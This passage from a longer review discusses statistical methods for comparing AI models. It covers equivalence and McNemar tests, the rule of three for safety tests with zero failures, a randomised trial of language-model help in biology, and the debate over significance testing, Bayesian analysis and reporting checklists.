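These changes cancel out in the total score, but they add to V, which makes equivalence harder to show. 71% of the comparisons showed neither equivalence within 2 points nor a significant difference, partly because of how Singh divided the data. More than three quarters of the comparisons cover a single MMLU subject, with about 250 questions on average, which is far too few for a 2-point margin. If the tests used the whole of MMLU, many more of them would show one or the other.

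Singh also audited published claims, following a plan fixed in advance that covered research papers, model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with a model) and vendors' documentation. Sixteen claims met the plan's criteria.

- None of the 16 declared a margin. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six cited a measured result.
- None released the individual answers for the tasks that the claim was about, so outsiders cannot run a paired test.
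- Five reported too little for Singh to assess the size of the evaluation.
- Of the other 11, ten had enough questions for a 2-point margin, if their disagreement rates were like those in the public records.

Most of the evaluations that Singh could assess were therefore large enough, and many of the claims may be true. The bigger problem is that the claims give no margin for what counts as "negligible", so no result could contradict them.

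Only the evaluation in the paper that introduced GPTQ, a compression method, used fewer questions than Singh's formula requires (1,838 instead of 2,010). Singh considers this finding uncertain because a slightly lower disagreement rate would reverse it. With the corrected formula, even the lower quartile of the disagreement rates gives a requirement of about 1,890 questions, so the finding depends less on the assumed rate than Singh thought.

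Equivalence between two compressed models may also not extend to the methods that produced them. In Singh's experiment with different calibration samples, described earlier, the better method depended on the sample in five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. The two methods were GPTQ and a rival, AWQ, and Singh gave both the same samples. The table shows GPTQ's lead in points for three of those five combinations:

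| Model and benchmark | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | +2.2 | +1.6 | −2.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | −2.9 | −1.4 | +1.2 | −2.8 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | −1.6 | −2.7 | −4.7 | +1.8 | −1.4 |

The MMLU reversals are more convincing. With 14,042 questions, each gap has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so +1.2 and −2.9 are too far apart to be noise from the questions. On GSM8K, where Singh used 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points. Averaging over the five samples gave a more stable ranking. When Singh resampled the questions and text samples together, the winner changed less than 5% of the time in six of the eight combinations.

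### Detecting a loss and ruling one out

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, test whether a compressed model has become worse. They use a one-sided exact McNemar test and combine results from up to six benchmarks in three ways. They flag a model if any of the three gives a p-value below 0.05.

They first checked that the test does not flag harmless changes. When they ran the same model again, or on different software or hardware, rounding errors switched 1.3% to 2.8% of answers between correct and incorrect. The test flagged none of these changes, but it flagged all three models that stored weights in 4 bits. One of those models had dropped from 57% to 18% accuracy, which turned out to point to a software bug.

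The rule flagged one model that had lost only 0.1 points, because two of the three ways of combining the results gave a p-value of about 0.013. The third, which pools the questions from all the benchmarks, gave 0.21. The smallest loss that was significant in the pooled test was 0.3 points, for a 70-billion-parameter model whose cache of intermediate results Kübler and colleagues stored in 8 bits. Out of 20,282 questions, the original alone was right on 453 and the modified version alone on 395, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.025. Their claim that the method can "confidently" attribute a loss of this size to real degradation is too strong, because a two-sided test would have given a p-value of just over 0.05, and the study tested 13 compressed models without correcting for their number. A real loss is still plausible, since the same change lowered a smaller model's score by 0.8 points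 with a p-value of 0.00002.

Another compressed version of the same 70-billion-parameter model lost 0.2 points, with a p-value of 0.063, and passed. The difference between passing and failing says little about which version to use, as the one-sided 95% limits on the loss show:

| Version | Observed loss | One-sided p-value | Flagged? | Largest loss the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit cache | 0.29 points | 0.025 | Yes | 0.52 points |
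| 8-bit weights and activations | 0.20 points | 0.063 | No | 0.40 points |

A company that can accept a loss of 1 point can use either model. Kübler and colleagues acknowledge that a model that barely passes may still be slightly worse, and a flagged model may be worth using if it is much cheaper.

A test for degradation also becomes easier to pass as the evaluation shrinks. With 200 questions, the test would rarely have flagged either version, so a developer who treats a pass as proof of no loss has a reason to run fewer questions. An equivalence test reverses this incentive, because a small evaluation gives a wide interval, which fails the test.

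### When there are no failures at all

Safety tests often find no failures, as when a model refuses all 300 harmful requests. The estimated failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher.

If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that the data allow, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is close to

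p = 3 / n

After 300 trials with no failure, the true failure rate could still be 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time gets through 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. In general, n trials with no failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, which is called the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

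The fault-detection system in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) raised no false alarms on 20 fault-free components. The paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false positive rate, below the 20% tolerance it had set in advance, and states that it is not claiming a rate of zero. It also reports a limit of 5.4% based on 54 combinations of component and operating condition, but this figure is only descriptive because the combinations reuse the same components and are not independent.

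The same problem can affect safety prompts. If the 300 requests are 30 rewordings of each of ten basic requests, and the model treats all rewordings alike, there are only ten independent trials, and the limit is 26% instead of 1%. A grader that misses half of the harmful answers would double the limit.

The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* lists this condition separately from having enough prompts. People who want harmful answers choose their wording to get them, so a 1% limit on ordinary requests does not limit their success rate.

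When a stronger attack finds no harmful answers, the result is better evidence that the model is safe. The same paper gives an invented example of a procedure that draws a harmful answer from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single attempt that draws no harmful answer is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. A fixed list of prompts that produces harm 0.1% of the time in unsafe models and 0.05% in safe ones would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to provide the same evidence. Measuring such rates for a real procedure would require models already known to be safe or unsafe.

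A non-significant difference between two failure counts does not show that the risks are equal. *PresenceBench* (2026) counted 6 safety failures in 72 cases when a language model followed a policy for adapting to the user's state, and 1 in 72 without the policy. The difference was not significant (p = 0.116), but its confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 15.7 points, so the policy could have raised the failure rate by 15 points. *PresenceBench* claims neither a safety cost nor a benefit, and treats the difference as a hypothesis to test in later work.

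### A trial that found no effect

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks.

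Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759, and the estimated ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Whether this result refutes a large benefit depends on how the claim expresses the benefit. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, a gain of about 22 percentage points. Applied to the published counts, the Newcombe method, a standard way to compare two small proportions, gives a confidence interval of about −10 to 7 points for the gain. The trial therefore refutes a gain of 22 points, and the gain of 15 points that experts and forecasters had predicted in a survey.

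But the result does not rule out a doubling of the success rate. Doubling 6.6% gives 13.2%, a gain of 6.6 points, and the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62. For someone worried about misuse, a doubling may matter even if most beginners still fail. The result therefore supports the paper's summary, that the models "did not substantially increase" completion, for the gain in points but not for the ratio.

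Hong and colleagues call the trial underpowered because far fewer people finished than expected. They estimate that it had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. They based these estimates on the success rate of the group without language models and chose the effect sizes separately from the observed effect, so they avoided the fallacy of observed power.

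The other tasks also show why readers need the intervals. On the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them. The difference was not significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.059). Its interval runs from about −2 to 29 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no benefit and with a very large one.

The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so its limits do not apply to later models. A new trial with a similar success rate in the control group would need roughly 250 people per group, more than three times as many as this trial had, to have 80% power to detect a doubling of that rate with a one-sided test.

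## Should machine learning use significance tests at all?

Most comparisons of models come without a significance test, and researchers disagree about whether that is a failing. Some want tests to be routine. Others think tests do more harm than good, would rather report only the size of a difference and its uncertainty, or prefer to calculate the probability that one model is better. From the same 1,000 questions, they would write different things about A and B:

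| View | Report on A and B |
|---|---|
| Test routinely | A's lead is not significant (p = 0.09) |
| Leave the choice of evidence to the researcher | A scored 72% and B 70%, with an account of where each one fails |
| Report intervals, not verdicts | A leads by 2.0 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 4.3) |
| Calculate probabilities | There is an 80% chance that A is better by more than 1 point |

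### Tests as protection against noise

Noisy experiments often produce a gap between two equally good methods, and a researcher who hopes one of them wins is likely to believe the gap is real. Dietterich and Demšar developed their procedures to prevent this mistake, and Card and colleagues want test sets large enough for a significance test to be useful. In 2020, Dror and colleagues published a textbook that recommends a test for each common measure in language processing.

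In *Warning*, Drummond and Japkowicz present the dispute as a debate, partly because they disagreed with each other. One side, "Revision", would improve the field's testing procedures, and the other, "Reform", would overhaul them. Revision's main argument is that if journals presented all ideas as equally useful, researchers would waste time coding algorithms that cannot do the task. Clever ideas often fail. In language processing, for example, brute-force statistical methods had beaten programs modelled on how people do the same tasks.

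Critics of significance tests argue that they give researchers much less information than they want. A test doesn't give the probability that a claim is true, and critics say its apparent rigour makes readers less critical. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) shows how testing can look more rigorous than it is. Of the 101 studies in the audit, 46 used significance tests, typically about 24 each, and one used 704. Only 28 of the 46 corrected for the number of tests. If no methods differed and the tests were independent, 24 uncorrected tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 71% of the time. But the other 55 studies had no protection against noise, so the audit is a better argument for correcting tests than for dropping them.

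### Tests as false authority

*Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* (Drummond, 2006) argued that significance tests lead reviewers to accept the wrong papers. Reviewers accepted marginal improvements because they were "statistically significant" and rejected novel ideas for insufficient evaluation. Drummond also thought the emphasis on measurable performance narrowed the field. Early researchers cared a lot about whether people could understand a classifier, but interest declined, partly because nobody knew how to measure understandability.

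Drummond objects on statistical grounds that the null hypothesis is almost never exactly true, so enough data will make any difference significant, and that benchmark data is rarely a random sample from any population. For example, a standard dataset of DNA sequences had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, while the ratio in real DNA is about 1 to 20. A p-value from that dataset is little evidence of performance on real DNA. Even Demšar ended the 2006 paper on comparing classifiers by reminding readers that some statisticians reject significance tests, and discussed their objections further in 2008.

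Drummond preferred to let researchers choose and justify their own evidence rather than replace one compulsory procedure with another. *the easygoing relationship between computer scientists and null hypothesis significance testing* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, mocks computer scientists for treating tests as the standard way to analyse data, for example by designing databases to run "zillions of t-tests simultaneously".

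A defender of significance tests can accept that no two models are exactly equal. A significant result then shows which model is better, and a team that cares only about gains of 2 points or more can test whether the gain exceeds 2 points instead of zero.

The argument that significance tests narrow the field has become harder to defend, because papers still compete for the top score even though few language model benchmarks come with any statistical testing. On the speech leaderboard in Oh's study, most pairs of models did not differ significantly, so routine testing would have blocked many claims of small improvements. Drummond's complaint about novel ideas is stronger. A paper that introduces an idea is usually exploratory, and a reviewer who demands a significant win encourages the author to keep trying comparisons until one is significant.

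### Intervals instead of verdicts

The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement warned against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. A confidence interval also shows how large the difference may be.

When a p-value is near the threshold, repeating the experiment can also easily change whether the result is significant. Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, calculated how often a significant result would be significant again, in the same direction, if researchers repeated the experiment with new data from the same population. Suppose method A beats method B on 29 of 44 datasets, which is just significant (p = 0.049). If A's true chance of winning on a dataset is 29/44, or 66%, it will win on at least 29 of 44 new datasets only 57% of the time.

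Berrar derived similar formulas for the Wilcoxon test across datasets and for the corrected t-test on ten-fold cross-validation:

| p-value of the first experiment | Estimated chance of a second significant result |
|---|---|
| Just under 0.05 | 50% to 57% |
| 0.01 | About 75% |
| 0.003 | About 95% |

These estimates make the strong assumption that the observed effect equals the true one. In the example with 44 datasets, the 95% confidence interval for A's chance of winning runs from 50.1% to 79.5%, so the chance of replication could be anywhere from 2.5% to 99%. Berrar calls an interval this wide useless in practice.

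The assumption also makes the estimates too high when a result is significant partly by luck. In one of Berrar's simulations, A won on about 15 of 20 datasets on average, and 54% of the 1,000 experiments gave a significant result. In 90 experiments, A happened to win on 18 datasets. A researcher who saw only one of those 90 would get a p-value of 0.0004 and calculate a 99% chance of replication, when the real chance was 54%.

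In four simulated studies, the formulas matched the actual replication rates fairly well. But Berrar compared each rate with the p-value of the average result in a large group of identical experiments, where chance variation had mostly averaged out. A published result usually comes from one experiment, which was published because it was significant. Replication rates can also be much lower when many true effects are small. Van Zwet and Goodman estimated a rate of 29% for medical trials with a p-value of 0.05. Berrar's figures also don't account for differences in random seeds, in software and in how researchers choose datasets.

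Berrar recommends keeping significance tests but aiming for a p-value of about 0.003. This target does not apply to every test. For McNemar's test with many questions, the same reasoning gives an 84% chance of replication at 0.003, and a 95% chance requires a p-value of about 0.0003. A stricter threshold also requires more data. Detecting a 2-point gap between A and B with 80% power would take about 5,070 questions at a significance level of 0.003, compared with 2,740 at 0.05.

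Berrar has also proposed replacing tests with confidence curves, which show the confidence intervals for every level in one graph. A's lead would have a 50% interval from 1.2 to 2.8 points, an 80% interval from 0.5 to 3.5 and a 99% interval from −1.0 to 5.0. The curve shows that leads near 2 points fit the data best and that the fit doesn't change abruptly at the edge of the 95% interval.

The main objection to replacing tests with intervals is that many readers only check whether the interval includes zero, which turns it back into a test. Some decisions, such as whether to replace B with A, also require a yes-or-no answer. In 2021, a task force appointed by the American Statistical Association's president defended p-values and significance tests as tools that add rigour when researchers apply and interpret them properly. This is consistent with the association's 2016 statement, which objected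 to relying on the threshold alone. A paper can give the p-value and the interval in the same sentence, so researchers rarely have to choose between them.

### The probability that A is better

Researchers usually want to know the probability that A is better than B, which neither a p-value nor a confidence interval gives. Williams therefore recommends a Bayesian analysis, following a 2017 tutorial by Benavoli, Corani, Demšar and Zaffalon. Demšar's 2006 paper had made significance tests standard for comparing classifiers, but by 2017 he was recommending an alternative.

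A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing how plausible each possible lead was before the experiment. Updating the prior with the data gives a posterior, which describes how plausible each lead is afterward. The researcher also chooses a region of practical equivalence, the range of differences too small to matter, which plays the same role as the margin in an equivalence test.

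For A and B, suppose the prior is flat, so that every lead was equally plausible beforehand. The posterior is then a bell curve centred on 2.0 points with a standard deviation of 1.2. If differences of up to 1 point do not matter, the researcher divides the area under the curve into three parts:

- 80% lies above 1 point, where A is better.
- 19% lies between −1 and 1, where the models are practically equal.
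- Less than 1% lies below −1, where B is better.

Williams draws a conclusion only if one of the three parts has at least 95% of the probability, so this result is inconclusive. But it is more informative than "not significant", because a company learns from it that A is probably better and is very unlikely to be worse by more than 1 point.

The answer depends on the region and the prior:

| Prior | Region of practical equivalence | A better | Practically equal | B better |
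|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | None | 95.5% | | 4.5% |
| Flat | ±1 point | 80% | 19% | 0.6% |
| Flat | ±2 points | 50% | 50% | Under 0.1% |
| Flat | ±4 points | 4.5% | 95.5% | Under 0.1% |
| Sceptical | ±1 point | 41% | 58% | 0.8% |

The sceptical prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. It would suit a team that has tried many changes like A's and found that most moved the score by a point or less.

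More data reduces the influence of the prior but not that of the region. If A still led by 2.0 points after 10,000 questions, the probability that it is better by more than 1 point would be 99.6% with the flat prior and 98% with the sceptical one. If the region is ±2 points and A's lead stays at 2.0, the probability that A is better by more than 2 points stays at 50% with the flat prior, however many questions the models answer.

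The same 1,000 questions can lead to three different verdicts, depending on the region of practical equivalence. With no region, the verdict is that A is better; with ±4 points, that the models are practically equal; and with ±1 point, that the result is undecided. The first verdict amounts to a one-sided test at the 5% level, so a researcher who applies this rule in either direction will declare a winner about 10% of the time when the models are equal.

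Default regions do not solve the problem, because different defaults can lead to different conclusions. A common default for measures without a natural unit is plus or minus a tenth of the standard deviation of the per-question differences. For A and B, this is ±3.7 points, which gives a 93% probability that the models are practically equal. Williams's Bayesian version of McNemar's test instead counts two models as practically equal if each wins between about 45% and 55% of the discordant questions. For A and B, this is ±1.4 points, which gives a 69% probability that A is better. The team should therefore choose the region in points before the experiment, as it would for an equivalence test.

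Williams applies the Bayesian McNemar test to a comparison of a graph neural network and a language model in 11 language pairs. The models had to pick which of two sentences mixing two languages had occurred naturally. On the 1,000 Danish-English items, only the graph network was right on 198 and only the language model on 159, which gives a p-value of 0.045. The Bayesian test is inconclusive, with a 57% probability that the graph network is better and a 43% probability that the two are practically equal. This is largely because the test's default setting counts differences of up to about 3.5 points here as practically equal, and the observed lead was 3.9. With a limit of 1 point, the probability that the graph network is better would be about 94%, still just short of the threshold.

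A Bayesian analysis can also account for the size of each win when it combines tasks. The graph network won four of the 11 language pairs, and the Friedman test, which uses only the number of wins, gives a p-value of 0.37. Williams's hierarchical model assumes that the 11 results come from a common distribution and uses the size of each win to predict the result on a new language pair. It gives a 74% probability that the models would be practically equal, 21% that the language model would be better and 5% that the graph network would be.

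Williams suggests that estimating the difference, with a region of practical equivalence, also reduces the problem of multiple comparisons. With a flat prior it does not, because A gets the same posterior whether it was the team's only model or the best of ten variants, so the estimate is not corrected for the winner's curse. To correct for this, the team needs a prior that reflects how much such variants usually differ.

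According to *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025), a talk by a philosopher of statistics, a central debate in the field is whether probability should control error rates or express belief. Both uses are helpful, but to different people. A company choosing between A and B needs to know which is probably better for it, and can set its own prior and region. A conference that publishes thousands of claims needs to limit how many are false, and its readers may not accept the author's prior. A test fixed in advance is therefore the safer choice for a paper's main claim.

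### Has the field done well without tests?

The computer scientist Ben Recht, who led the team that rebuilt the ImageNet test set, doubts that machine learning needs significance tests. In *standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) argues that the big advances of the past 15 years came from ideas that felt right, such as larger image networks, the Adam optimizer and the attention mechanism in modern language models. He sees statistics as a set of rules for approval, which make sense for new drugs, but says nobody has shown that they improve conference papers. On a benchmark of 15 hard mathematics problems, he would just read the answers, since a machine solving even one is interesting.

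In *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025), Gelman agrees that language models would continue to succeed without new statistical ideas, but thinks they would still benefit from them. Jessica, a contributor to Gelman's blog, accepts in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025) that machine learning exposes cherry-picked results more readily than social science does, because later researchers try to reproduce them. But Jessica does not see why that excuses authors from reporting uncertainty, and asks what else would restrain exaggerated claims.

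Recht's argument works for large effects that are easy to check. If A led B by 10 points on 1,000 questions, with the same disagreement rate, the lead would be almost nine standard errors, and anyone who reran the comparison would see it, so a formal test would add nothing.

Replication is an unreliable check when the gap between two models is small. If models A and B were equally good, a rerun on 1,000 new questions would put A ahead again about half the time, so a single successful rerun would be weak evidence. Replication also fails as a check when few people repeat the work. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected results for 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, and 98.2% of them had results from only one party. Other results may exist outside the collection, but most published scores seem to have no second result to compare with. Training runs that cost millions of dollars are even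 less likely to be repeated.

Reruns can also take years to correct the record. Many papers had claimed large speedups over AdamW before Wen and colleagues tuned the optimizers equally. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) compares 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on methods that learn from networks, such as papers linked by citations. On older datasets with a lot of text, many of the papers have no result that beats a plain neural network, a baseline that a new method should easily outperform.

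Significance tests would not have caught most of these claims either, because a weak baseline produces a difference in performance that isn't due to chance. Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, wants only one mandate, stronger norms for releasing code, data and models, which would suit these claims better. Open code lets other researchers find poor tuning and bugs, and a significance test guards against luck, so a claim of a small improvement needs both.

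### What papers report now

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, makes authors complete a checklist with every submission. It first required a reproducibility checklist in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that only 34% of respondents found the answers useful for evaluating submissions.

Recht traces how the statistical question grew after the conference introduced a broader checklist in 2021. At first, the question covered only whether authors had reported error bars, for example across random seeds, which Recht considers reasonable. The organisers added other information about statistical significance in 2023 and detailed guidance in 2024. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces this guidance, under which authors should state which source of variation an error bar covers,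 how they calculated it and what it assumes.

Researchers should also say whether an error bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. For five training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so a reader who confuses the two could misjudge the precision by a factor of more than two. Gelman considers the checklist bureaucratic and its focus on error bars and significance too narrow.

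Williams points out that the checklist mainly covers error bars for each model separately. An author can therefore satisfy it without reporting the paired standard error of the difference. For A and B, that standard error is much smaller than the two error bars suggest.

Authors may also answer "no" if they give a reason. For example, *paper information checklist*, a copy of the guidance, accepts the cost of computing error bars. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) answers "no" because its researchers could not afford to repeat full training runs. It adds that results were consistent when they reran the evaluation, a check that covers variation in testing but not in training.

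Nobody systematically checks the answers authors give on the checklist. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) notes that the checklist relies on self-reporting. NeurIPS tried a language model as an assistant for authors in 2024, but it could check only whether a paper claimed to report error bars.

Reports published outside conferences give much less detail. *Evaluation Cards* examined 50,461 results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. The limit on answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outside evaluator reported, developers gave an average of 0% of the basic settings and outside evaluators gave 16.6%.

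*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined the descriptions that accompany fine-tuned language models. In a random sample of 198, 73% reported scores, but only three (1.5%) gave results from more than one training run. None of the 98 descriptions in a sample of top models did. Two descriptions stated that the published model was the best of three seeds, which at least lets readers allow for the winner's curse. More than half of the random sample listed a fixed seed, and 84% of those used 42. A fixed seed helps others repeat the run, but it doesn't show how the method would do with another seed.

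New models can also attract papers faster than anyone can check them. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 28 papers published within nine days of the release of Jev, a commercial model that chooses among options instead of writing text. Several papers claimed that Jev matched the model it replaced, often based on tests where scores were close to the maximum. Such tests leave few discordant questions, which only one of the two models answers correctly, so they can hide a difference that would appear on harder tests.

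Missing information also limits how later researchers can use published scores. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* runs Welch's t-test when both results have a standard deviation, and assumes four runs if a paper doesn't give the number. When neither result has a standard deviation, it treats any difference as significant. This rule favours papers that report no uncertainty, because even a lead of 0.1 points counts as significant. Marking such pairs as unresolved would be fairer, and would give authors a reason to report how much their results vary.
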